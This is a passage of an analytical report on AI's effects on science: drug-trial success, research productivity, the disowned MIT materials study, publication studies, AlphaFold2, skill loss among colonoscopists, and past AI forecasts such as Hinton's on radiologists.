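Scannell and Bosley also suggest why predictive validity may have fallen. A good model of a disease leads to good drugs, and researchers then have less reason to work on that disease. Tests on bacteria in a dish predict fairly well whether an antibiotic will work, for example, and doctors have had good antibiotics for decades. Researchers are left with diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the animal models are poor.

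AI can improve either number, but so far companies have mostly used it to generate and screen more molecules. It may raise the correlation for simple properties such as toxicity, which would fit the phase 1 results. Predicting whether a target matters in a disease is harder, because a program needs data on drugs whose effects in patients are known, and each drug requires a trial. This may also be why AlphaFold2's structures have had no clear effect on early drug research.

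Faster discovery and better choice of drugs bring different gains. Suppose discovery takes four years and the trials take eight. Halving the discovery stage cuts the total from twelve years to ten, and even instant discovery would leave eight. Now suppose the timetable stays the same, but choosing better drugs raises the phase 2 success rate from 30% to 40%. Of every 100 drugs that enter phase 2, 40 go on instead of 30. If the extra drugs do at least as well in phase 3 as the others, the company gets a third more successes from the same number of candidates. Halving the discovery stage brings each drug to patients two years earlier, but it doesn't increase the number of drugs unless someone pays for more trials.

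### Whether trials could be shorter

Optimists reply that the eight years could shrink. Better targets would mean fewer wasted trials, better patient selection could make trials smaller, and regulators could change the rules. Jayanth, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, expects AI to improve results especially in phases 2 and 3, because many companies now use it to find and test targets.

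Good evidence shows that better targets help drugs succeed, though most of it isn't about AI. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel, Painter and colleagues found that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval if human genetic evidence linked its target to the disease. AI might find more such links or combine them with other data, but rentosertib is still the most advanced test of a target found by AI.

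Companies could also use AI to avoid trials that are likely to fail. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reviews programs that predict a trial's outcome before it starts. One of them, HINT, has F1 scores of 0.665, 0.620 and 0.847 for phases 1, 2 and 3. An F1 score combines the share of predicted successes that come true with the share of actual successes that the program predicts. The phase 2 score is the lowest, and a program that always predicts success would match it on a set of trials in which 45% succeed. Another program in the review predicts approvals fairly well, but it relies partly on the results of earlier trials, which a chemist choosing a target doesn't have, and on the sponsor's history, which the chemist can't change.

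Selecting the right patients can make a trial much smaller. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the drug's average effect. If only half of all patients can respond, the average effect in a trial that admits everyone is half as large as in a trial of responders alone, so the trial needs four times as many people. A trial of responders has to screen two people for each one it admits, but that is only half as many people as the larger trial enrolls. Doctors already use genetic tests to select cancer patients this way. AI might find markers for other diseases, but they would help only if they predict who responds.

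AI could also speed up recruitment, which Blekhman counts among the steps that take years. ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI may be key to streamline patient allocation to clinical trials* describes a test in which a language model compared 108 cancer patients with the entry rules of early trials. Doctors confirmed 41 of the 47 matches it proposed (87%). The test shows that a language model can match patients to trials, but it does not show that any trial recruited patients faster.

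Changes to the rules and organisation of trials have the clearest record of saving time. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first Covid-19 patients in March 2020 and by mid-June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. It used a short protocol that many hospitals could follow at once, and it didn't need AI. It also had thousands of new patients a week and a quick outcome to measure, death within 28 days.

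For slower diseases, regulators can accept a proxy measure. The FDA has done so since 1992 through accelerated approval, mainly for cancer drugs, and asks companies to confirm the benefit later. When Bishal Gyawali and colleagues reviewed 93 such approvals in 2019, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 19. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial already relies on a proxy, measuring lung capacity instead of survival. It still has to treat each patient for a year, because scarred lungs lose capacity slowly.

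## Research productivity in fields and firms

For decades drug companies screened more molecules but got fewer new drugs per dollar, so whether research has become more productive depends on the measure. Papers per scientist are easy to count, but a paper may add little. Results per unit of effort, such as new drugs per dollar, come closer to what most people mean by progress. Effects on products or health, such as longer survival, matter most but take years to appear. AI could greatly increase the number of papers without changing the other two measures.

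### Results per researcher

The best-known measurements of results per unit of effort come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (the second author is Charles Jones, who also worked on the weak-links model). They define

research productivity = growth rate of the outcome / effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity by dividing the percentage growth rate of an outcome, such as a crop's yield or the number of transistors on a chip, by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the average income of men with a college degree. An industry that spends $10 million a year on research when a graduate earns $10,000 has 1,000 effective researchers. If it later spends $1.8 billion a year when a graduate earns $100,000, it has 18,000. If the outcome grew at the same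 percentage rate throughout, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 18.

Since 1971 the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. This is a steady growth rate of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers, and found that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give increases from 8-fold to 26-fold. For Intel alone the increase is 347-fold, mainly because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so a growing firm's own figures can be a poor guide to its field.

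Research productivity fell by about 5% a year in raising the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and at a similar rate in reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed to a little over half its earlier rate, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. If such trends continue, AI will have to keep improving research just to hold growth steady. In the chip industry, a tool that doubled every researcher's productivity would make up for about ten years of decline.

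These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts as much as going from 1 billion to 2 billion. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each one in 2014 added roughly 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as a researcher in 1971, but counts as 18 times less productive. Bloom and colleagues grant that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages are the right measure for someone who wants living standards to keep rising by 2% a year, but a decline in productivity measured this way doesn't show that researchers are having fewer good ideas.

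Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, count patents instead. They find that firms now get more patents per unit of research input, and that the relationship between a firm's growth in patents and its growth in output per worker has stayed fairly steady over four decades. The growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. This conclusion depends on patents measuring ideas consistently over time. If firms increasingly split one invention into several patents, patent counts rise without a gain in productivity, and the shortfall would appear in the calculation as slower growth from other causes.

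If good ideas have become scarce, AI that finds more of them should raise growth. But an article in Asterisk argues that ideas may have become harder to sell, not harder to find. In that case, a firm with ten times as many ideas would still struggle to bring them to market.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had declined in more than 85% of the firms they studied, by about 10% a year on average. Their data end before firms had today's AI tools, and neither they nor Fort measured how AI affects a firm's research. Measuring that would require following a tool from its introduction in a laboratory to the resulting inventions and products. A November 2024 preprint seemed to do this, but it is no longer usable as evidence.

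Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, wrote the paper. He described an AI tool that a large, unnamed American company had given to 1,018 scientists who developed new materials. The scientists specified the properties they wanted, and the tool proposed recipes. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that the tool led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. The paper also claimed that the scientists who were already most successful gained most, and that many scientists disliked using the tool. The claimed gains were smaller for products than for materials, as one would expect from Amdahl's law, which may have made the paper more convincing.

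*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Dugan and Lahart, 2025) describes how quickly Toner-Rodgers's study spread. A witness cited it in testimony to Congress the month it came out, *Nature* covered it, and the *Wall Street Journal* published a picture of Toner-Rodgers between two of his mentors, one of them Daron Acemoglu. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* adds that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service referred to it.

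In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to Acemoglu and to David Autor, another MIT economist who had championed the work. Elkan thought the tool was too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and didn't see why either would keep such a success secret. Later that month Corning complained to a United Nations agency about a web domain that used its name, and the agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Both companies told the *Journal* that they had not run the experiment or given him data. The paper's drafts were also inconsistent. Between the April and September 2024 drafts, the number of research teams fell from 421 to 221, and the share of idea generation credited to AI fell from over three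 quarters to 57%.

On 16 May 2025 MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* announced that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. The preprint server arXiv removed the paper, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, according to The Atlantic. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real, and that he had faked the data-use agreement after the company wanted to withdraw. Even if that is true, outsiders cannot check the data.

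The percentages should therefore not be used even as rough estimates, including in forecasts. The disavowal also isn't evidence that AI fails to help materials companies. Companies' own reports, such as Insilico's on the speed of its drug discovery, are a weak substitute. A convincing study would give the tool to randomly chosen teams first, let outsiders inspect the data, and run long enough to see which inventions become products.

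### Scientists who use AI

Publication records are public, so researchers know more about how AI use relates to papers than about how it relates to products. The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times the citations. Among scientists who began as junior members of a team, AI users took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for non-users.

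To find papers that used AI, Hao and colleagues trained the language model BERT to recognise them from their titles and abstracts. They first trained it on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, along with a random sample of other papers. They then used the model to find more venues that publish mostly AI research, and trained it again on papers from those. Experts labelled a sample of papers, and the model's F1 score against their labels was 0.875. The model identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75% of the total.

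This method misses any use of AI that the title and abstract don't mention. It also defines AI broadly. The most common methods in the identified papers include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which scientists used to sort and simplify data long before chatbots existed. The study's findings are therefore mainly about older machine learning, although a preliminary analysis of papers since 2023 gave similar results.

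The threefold gap doesn't show what would happen if an average scientist took up AI. Able and well-funded scientists may be more likely to try new methods, and they would publish more anyway. The study's definition of an AI user can also create a gap, because one AI paper is enough to qualify and people who write more papers have more chances to write one. Suppose AI has no effect on output, half of all scientists write 2 papers in a career, the other half write 20, and every paper has a 1% chance of using AI. Then about 2% of the first group and 18% of the second would count as users, and users would average about 18 papers while non-users averaged about 10.

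Hao and colleagues tried to address this by comparing scientists whose early careers were similar. The gap remained, and they concluded that AI itself contributes to it. But two scientists with similar early careers may still differ in ambition, or one may later join a laboratory with more money and data. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot fully establish cause and effect.

Research productivity also depends on how many people work on each paper. Teams on AI papers averaged 5.6 members and other teams averaged 6.9, with most of the difference in junior scientists. AI may have done work that juniors used to do. AI projects may also use existing data more often and so need fewer people at the laboratory bench.

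### Language models and the number of papers

Following the same people before and after they adopt a tool is a better way to separate its effect from the kind of person who adopts it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, did this with 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and recorded how its word choice differed from that of the originals. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract showed this pattern, then compared the change in that author's output with that of similar authors who had not adopted the tool.

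After adopting AI tools, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. The increase was 53% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60% on SSRN, which covers mostly social science and law. These gains are far smaller than the threefold gap between AI users and others in the natural sciences, though the two comparisons also involve different tools and years.

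The gains were largest for people who probably write English as a second language. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% more for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that the models helped mainly by making writing faster. But by Amdahl's law, even instant writing could raise output by 89% only if writing had taken at least 47% of an author's working time. That seems high for biologists, so part of the increase probably has other causes. Authors might have cleared a backlog of unpublished results, split their work into more papers, or used the models for programming too.

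The method may also exaggerate the effect. The date of adoption is always the date of a paper, so an author entering a busy period is more likely to be counted as a new adopter. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown causation. Their data end before the release of reasoning models, which can do much more of the research itself.

They then tested whether polished writing still indicates good research. They measured a text's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. More complex papers were more likely to be published if they had no signs of AI writing, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Many of the preprints were only months old, so some good ones would not yet have been published. But reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed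 the same reversal.

Editors could treat complex, fluent writing as a sign of a careful paper because it took effort to produce. Now that a model can produce it in seconds, editors are losing a quick way to sort manuscripts while receiving more of them. Kusumegi and colleagues expect some editors to rely more on authors' reputation and institution, which would disadvantage the newcomers the models help most. They suggest AI reviewers could check methods and claims instead, but leave open whether this would work. If it doesn't, reviewing could become the bottleneck.

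### Whether AI narrows science

Scientists could also publish more while studying fewer subjects. Hao and colleagues report that AI use shrinks the range of topics by 4.63%. To measure the range, they used a program that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers from a field, found their average position c, and calculated

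knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

the distance from c to the farthest paper pᵢ. They did the same for 1,000 other papers and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, and AI papers had the smaller range in more than 70% of some 200 subfields.

This result comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. AI papers are fewer than 1% of the total, and even a narrow group of papers can add new subjects to science. Science as a whole would narrow only if scientists gave up more unusual projects to write AI papers. The similarity between AI papers may also come partly from their vocabulary. The programs that detect AI papers and map their subjects both use titles and abstracts, so a phrase like "neural network" could help to label two papers as AI and also place them closer together on the map. Comparing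 AI papers with papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy, would show how large this effect is.

The study's figure of 22% less engagement between scientists is based on citations among papers that cite the same earlier paper. If n papers cite it, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and engagement is the share of those pairs in which one paper cites the other. With 10 papers there are 45 pairs. If 9 pairs are linked, engagement is 20%, and a fall of 22% would leave 7 linked pairs. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI papers attract "lonely crowds" who work on a popular subject without building on each other's work. But a useful tool would produce the same pattern, because a geologist and a cancer researcher may both cite the paper behind a method and have no reason to cite each other. The study's data give some support to this reading, since the papers that cite an AI paper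 cover a range of subjects 3.46% wider than those that cite other papers.

Other evidence suggests that AI broadens what scientists read or study:

| Evidence | Tool | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Mostly older machine learning | AI papers with other papers | AI papers cover a narrower range |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Language models | The same authors before and after adoption, relative to non-adopters | Authors cite more books and slightly newer, less-cited work |
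| Sun and colleagues | AlphaFold2 | Novelty of solved proteins with its earlier trend | The decline in novelty stopped |
| Mohnen and Gans | AlphaFold2 | Well-predicted proteins with others | More follow-up structures, no rise in first structures |

Kusumegi and colleagues also measured what people read, which doesn't require detecting AI text. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began to open books there 26% more often, relative to people who came through Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. This result is still compatible with a narrowing of research topics, because people can read more widely without studying more varied topics.

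The conflict with protein research may arise because only some uses of AI require training data. Scientists who train models need many examples, so they are drawn to subjects that already have them. Hao and colleagues found that the supply of data strongly influenced where scientists used AI, while a topic's original impact and funding priority made almost no difference. A biologist who looks up an AlphaFold2 prediction needs no training data, even for a protein whose structure nobody has measured. Training models could therefore narrow a field while finished predictions widen it. None of these studies tests this explanation, and the two AlphaFold2 studies disagree about novelty even within one field. A direct test would measure the range of topics separately for papers that train models and papers that only use their predictions.

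To find out whether science as a whole has narrowed, researchers also need to compare whole fields over time. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) uses about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 to examine whether topics within each discipline have become less diverse and whether the links between papers changed after 2022. Its title suggests there has been no dramatic effect so far, but doesn't rule out a narrowing of a few per cent.

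## The work and skills of scientists

Counts of papers show how much scientists publish, but they say little about how scientists spend their days or which skills they keep. AI can affect the work in four ways:

- It can replace a task. In Berkeley's A-Lab, robots mix and heat powders that chemists used to prepare by hand.
- It can change a task. Crystallographers solve about as many structures as before AlphaFold2, as Hill and Stein found, but many now start from a predicted shape.
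- It can create a task. When ECMWF upgraded its physical weather model in 2026, its staff had to retrain the learned model that depends on it.
- It can weaken a skill through disuse. The best-known case comes from medicine, where experienced Polish doctors found fewer precancerous growths on their own after they began using AI, although the cause is in dispute.

### Who gained from AlphaFold2

In *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, Yu (2026) compared structural biologists with other life scientists before and after AlphaFold2 became available. The structural biologists published about as many papers as before, but citations to their new projects rose by 10%, they published 4% more in high-impact journals, and they moved away from their earlier lines of research. The comparison may understate the effect, because other life scientists could also use AlphaFold2's predictions. The Innovation Growth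 Lab (2025) also found only a small difference in output, with laboratories that built on AlphaFold2 publishing 5.1% more.

Scientists who were already highly cited benefited most. They were twice as likely as less-cited colleagues to successfully incorporate AlphaFold2 into their research, and the gap in citations between the two groups widened. Few scientists may therefore have had a gain close to the 10% average. For example, if two scientists have 100 citations each and eight have 10 each, a 14% gain for the first two and none for the rest raises the total from 280 to 308, which is also a 10% gain.

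Yu also found that papers on protein structures had lead authors with more years of experience after AlphaFold2 than before. Hao and colleagues found that AI users come to lead projects 1.4 years sooner than other scientists. Both findings can be true, because Hao and colleagues compared users with non-users, while Yu followed one field over time. For example, if everyone used to wait 8 years to lead a project, and AI users now wait 8.5 and others 10, AI users lead sooner than others even though everyone waits longer than before. The increase in lead authors' experience could also mean that fewer young scientists are entering structural biology.

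Some laboratories changed whom they hired. *Responding to Advances in AI* (Cavalli, 2024) studied academic laboratories that competed in CASP, the protein prediction contest where the first AlphaFold did very well in 2018. Specialist laboratory heads expanded their groups and hired more computer scientists, while generalists shrank theirs and shifted towards people with broader skills.

Agrawal and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret predictions, but Cavalli's own summary mentions computer scientists. Hiring biologists would suggest that checking had become the bottleneck, while hiring computer scientists suggests that the laboratories wanted to build or adapt AI themselves. The laboratories were also unusual because they already predicted structures by computer and AlphaFold competed with them directly.

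### Forecasters, chemists and mathematicians

This report's evidence on daily work in other fields comes from individual projects and the views of people close to them, so it can't show how common a change is.

Forecasters who use ECMWF's products can now choose between learned and physical forecasts. To choose well, they have to know the usual faults of each. Learned ensembles, for example, tend to predict a cyclone's path better than its strongest winds. It would take a survey to find out how often forecasters overrule the learned models, and whether they are right to.

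Chemists in automated laboratories do less mixing and measuring, but they still do much of the work around the machines. At Argonne, for example, they buy and prepare the chemicals. They also have to judge the machines' results, as the A-Lab dispute showed.

Agrawal and colleagues describe a similar dispute about metal-organic frameworks, crystals full of tiny cavities. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model for finding frameworks that can capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the selected materials would bind the gas as predicted, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A.J. Medford of Georgia Tech replied that the team had wanted to try out better techniques, not conclusively identify new materials.

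Mathematicians used to formalise proofs by hand, but an AI model can now formalise even a very long one in less than a day. The work left for people is mostly reading, as when five physicists compared the Yang–Mills theorem in Lean with the original problem. Besides knowing Lean, the reader has to know the subject well enough to notice a wrong definition.

Agrawal and colleagues add that people must still decide which conjectures are worth proving and whether a result contributes anything. They also wrote in March 2026 that a mathematician has to supply the high-level intuition for a proof. OpenAI says its agents have since found the Navier–Stokes proof themselves, so a mathematician may no longer always have to supply that intuition.

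### Expertise in using AI

Agrawal and colleagues use two models to explain who benefits from AI. The first divides scientists into AI experts, who know both their field and the tools, and ordinary scientists, who know only their field. As AI improves, it can be used for more tasks, but only by the experts, so the gain depends on how many experts there are.

A simplified version, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, shows why. Let AI be usable for a share t of all tasks. Experts are a share e of scientists and do only those tasks, at which AI makes them A times as productive. Output per scientist is

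Y = (A·e/t)^t · ((1−e)/(1−t))^(1−t).

The first bracket is the amount of work on each AI task, and the second is the amount on each other task. When t rises, experts can use AI on more tasks, but they are spread more thinly.

Suppose A is 4 and t rises from 30% to 40%. Output rises by 12% if 30% of scientists are experts, but by only 6% if 20% are. If 10% are, spreading them over all the new tasks would slightly lower output, so laboratories would do better to leave most of those tasks to ordinary scientists. Experts can also earn more when they are scarce. Once t reaches 40%, they would earn 2.7 times as much as ordinary scientists if they made up 20% of the total, and 1.6 times as much if they made up 30%.

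In the second model everyone can use AI, but scientists differ in what they know about their field. A tool "opens" a task if it lets people without narrow training do it, and "closes" the task if it helps only specialists. Output depends on the geometric mean of the number of people working on each task, which drops sharply if any task has too few. For 12 scientists spread evenly over three tasks the mean is 4, but for groups of 8, 3 and 1 it is 2.9. Agrawal and colleagues think materials science could have such a shortage if AI draws people into designing materials and leaves too few to make them.

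Evidence on who gains most is mixed. Yu's result fits a tool that helps specialists, and the hiring of computer scientists in Cavalli's study fits the idea that AI expertise is valuable. But language models seem to have raised output most for authors who probably write English as a second language, and in a Norwegian trial AI helped inexperienced doctors find growths in the bowel but made no clear difference to experienced ones. This may be because a tool helps weaker users most when it supplies the skill they lack. AlphaFold2 supplies a protein structure, which a scientist must still turn into a good project, and well-cited scientists probably have more ideas, staff and equipment for doing so.

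None of these studies tests the main prediction of the first model. A highly cited biologist is not necessarily an expert in AI, and the Norwegian doctors all had the same standard training in the tool. A proper test would compare how much the same new tool improved results in similar fields or institutions with different shares of AI experts. Both models also assume that AI will struggle to match human judgement for about ten years. If it catches up sooner, the supply of human experts will matter less.

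### Skills lost through disuse

The strongest direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the tool on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

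The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors were probably missing mostly the less dangerous ones.

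The doctors were also busier. After Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London thought the extra workload might explain the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying.

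Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before AI was introduced. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain this, since either would lower detection both with and without AI. The numbers also fit the explanation Budzyń and colleagues suggest, that AI looks helpful in trials partly because doctors who use it regularly get worse without it.

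*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A later trial looked for the same effect and didn't find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

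| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change among the inexperienced doctors. The experienced doctors showed no significant change either, but the confidence interval for their odds ratio (0.76 to 1.12) is consistent with a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

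The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If doctors pay less attention while they are used to having help, detection could fall in Poland and recover in Norway without anyone losing a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that users of AI may become less motivated and focused.

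Long disuse may damage skills more. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes Tapani Rinta-Kahila's 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated, non-AI software for more than a decade. By the time they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Some scientists, such as chemists who read hundreds of spectra or diffraction patterns, search images for small signs that are easy to miss, as doctors do during a colonoscopy. They may get worse at it if software does most of the reading. But many scientists work more slowly and on more varied problems, and colleagues can check a written analysis later, whereas a doctor who misses a growth may never find out.

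Losing a skill is also harmless if nobody needs it any more. Few economists need to invert a matrix by hand, for example. Forgetting how to fit a diffraction pattern is worse for a chemist, because someone has to notice when the software gets one wrong. The colonoscopy results don't measure this risk, but researchers could do so by asking chemists who have used automated fitting for years to find errors in its output, and comparing them with chemists who still do the fitting themselves.

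### What beginners learn

Beginners in science often search the literature, write analysis code, prepare samples and take routine measurements. AI and robots can now do parts of all these tasks. Hao and colleagues found that teams on AI papers have fewer junior members, which suggests that there is less of this work to do, but their data do not show which tasks have gone.

Demand for this kind of help seems strong. Fengli Xu, who worked on that study, sometimes asks scientists at his lectures whether AlphaFold would help their research, and few raise their hands. When he offers them a junior PhD student instead, 80% to 90% say yes, according to *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* (Brown, 2026). The poll is informal, but it suggests that many scientists would like AI to do the work that trainees now learn from.

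An experiment by the AI company Anthropic suggests that some of this work does teach judgement. Scientific American reports that Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers without AI scored 67% on average, and those with AI scored 50%. They did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill they would need to check an assistant's code. The quiz followed a single task, so it can't show whether the gap would last or whether the engineers would learn from later mistakes.

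The Norwegian trial covered a longer period but leaves the same uncertainty. Its inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but without it they did no better than before, even though an average of about 17 months had passed. They might have improved if they had practised without AI, or they might already have learned most of what practice could teach them. The trial had no group of inexperienced doctors who trained without AI, so it cannot show which is true.

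Students can learn something useful from routine laboratory work. At Argonne, condensation on the seals of sample plates distorted the readings. When a result looks odd, a student who has filled and sealed such plates may be more likely to suspect the seal than one who has only seen the data. But students probably learn much less from preparing their five-hundredth plate than their fifth, so a laboratory could automate most of this work and still let each student do some of it.

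Agrawal and colleagues also discuss a model by Acemoglu and others in which the harm spreads beyond the individual. When people work something out for themselves, they add to the general knowledge that others rely on. If accurate AI advice leads them to stop doing this, that shared knowledge shrinks, and in the worst case it disappears. The model shows how this could happen, but not that scientists are close to that point. Finding out would require following students for years, some trained with AI and some without, and testing how well each group catches errors in the AI's output.

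## Past predictions that AI would transform a science

Whether a student should still learn to read spectra or fit diffraction patterns depends on what AI will be able to do by the time the student qualifies. People have been forecasting AI's abilities since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have now passed.

### How to grade a prediction

To grade a prediction, we need to know who made it and when, what would make it true, its deadline, and what happened. Many well-known predictions have no date or no clear test. It also matters whether a prediction is about a *capability*, meaning something a machine will be able to do, such as prove a theorem, or a *practical effect*, such as how many new drugs reach patients.

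Famous predictions are a biased sample, because people like to retell the ones that failed badly. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasts turn out about right. If writers retell half of the 20 misses but only one in 20 of the hits, readers hear about 10 misses and 4 hits, and may conclude that most such forecasts fail.

### Theorems, expert systems and chemical libraries

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important mathematical theorem". *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces their list, which also includes the prediction that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

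The prediction about a theorem is harder to grade. Almost fifty years after it was made, Colton concluded in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* that no computer had yet both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accept as important. Programs had found important conjectures, and other programs had proved well-known results. The proofs of 2026 fulfil the prediction, 58 years late, if "discover" means finding the proof, but not if the computer must also think of the theorem, because people had posed the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem long before.

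In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and others at Stanford began work on DENDRAL, a program to identify organic molecules. It listed the structures a molecule could have and used chemists' rules to discard those that didn't fit the molecule's mass spectrum, a record of the masses of its fragments. DENDRAL worked well on some families of molecules and became a model for *expert systems*, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists.

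Many of these predictions were too vague to check, but in 1970 the physician William Schwartz predicted that by 2000 computers would act as a powerful extension of the doctor's intellect. An expert system called MYCIN soon chose antibiotics about as well as specialists did in a test. Hospitals never used it routinely, though, and in 2000 few doctors relied on a computer for a diagnosis.

Drug companies automated much of their chemistry in the 1990s with very little AI. In *combinatorial chemistry*, chemists join sets of building blocks in every combination, so three sets of 100 blocks give a million molecules. In *high-throughput screening*, robots test a library of such molecules against a target. Both methods worked, and companies hoped they would bring many more new drugs. David Newman and Gordon Cragg later reviewed the drugs approved from 1981 to mid-2006 and found only one, the cancer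 drug sorafenib, that began as a new compound from a combinatorial library. They added that the methods had helped chemists improve compounds found in other ways. Meanwhile, the number of new drugs per dollar of research kept falling.

### Hinton on radiologists

The best-known AI forecast of the past decade was about medicine, though medicine is not a science in the same sense as chemistry. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and that people should stop training radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates the forecast about reading images from the advice about training, which depended on many things outside Hinton's expertise.

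The 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and there is still a shortage. Specialist training in radiology often takes five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, few or no new radiologists would have qualified from around 2022.

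Hinton said in 2025 that his prediction had been only about image analysis. He seems to have been too optimistic even about that. Gans cites an article by Deena Mousa, who found that most programs detect a single condition in one type of scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford told Knowable Magazine that a program may interpret certain images more reliably on average than a skilled radiologist and still make mistakes a person would not.

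A perfect image reader would not have made radiologists obsolete either. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. They spend the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. By Amdahl's law, if AI did all the diagnosis, each radiologist could handle

1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

times as many cases. But case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster. With 25% more cases, hospitals would still need 1.25/1.5, or 83%, as many radiologists as before. American public insurance also pays for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

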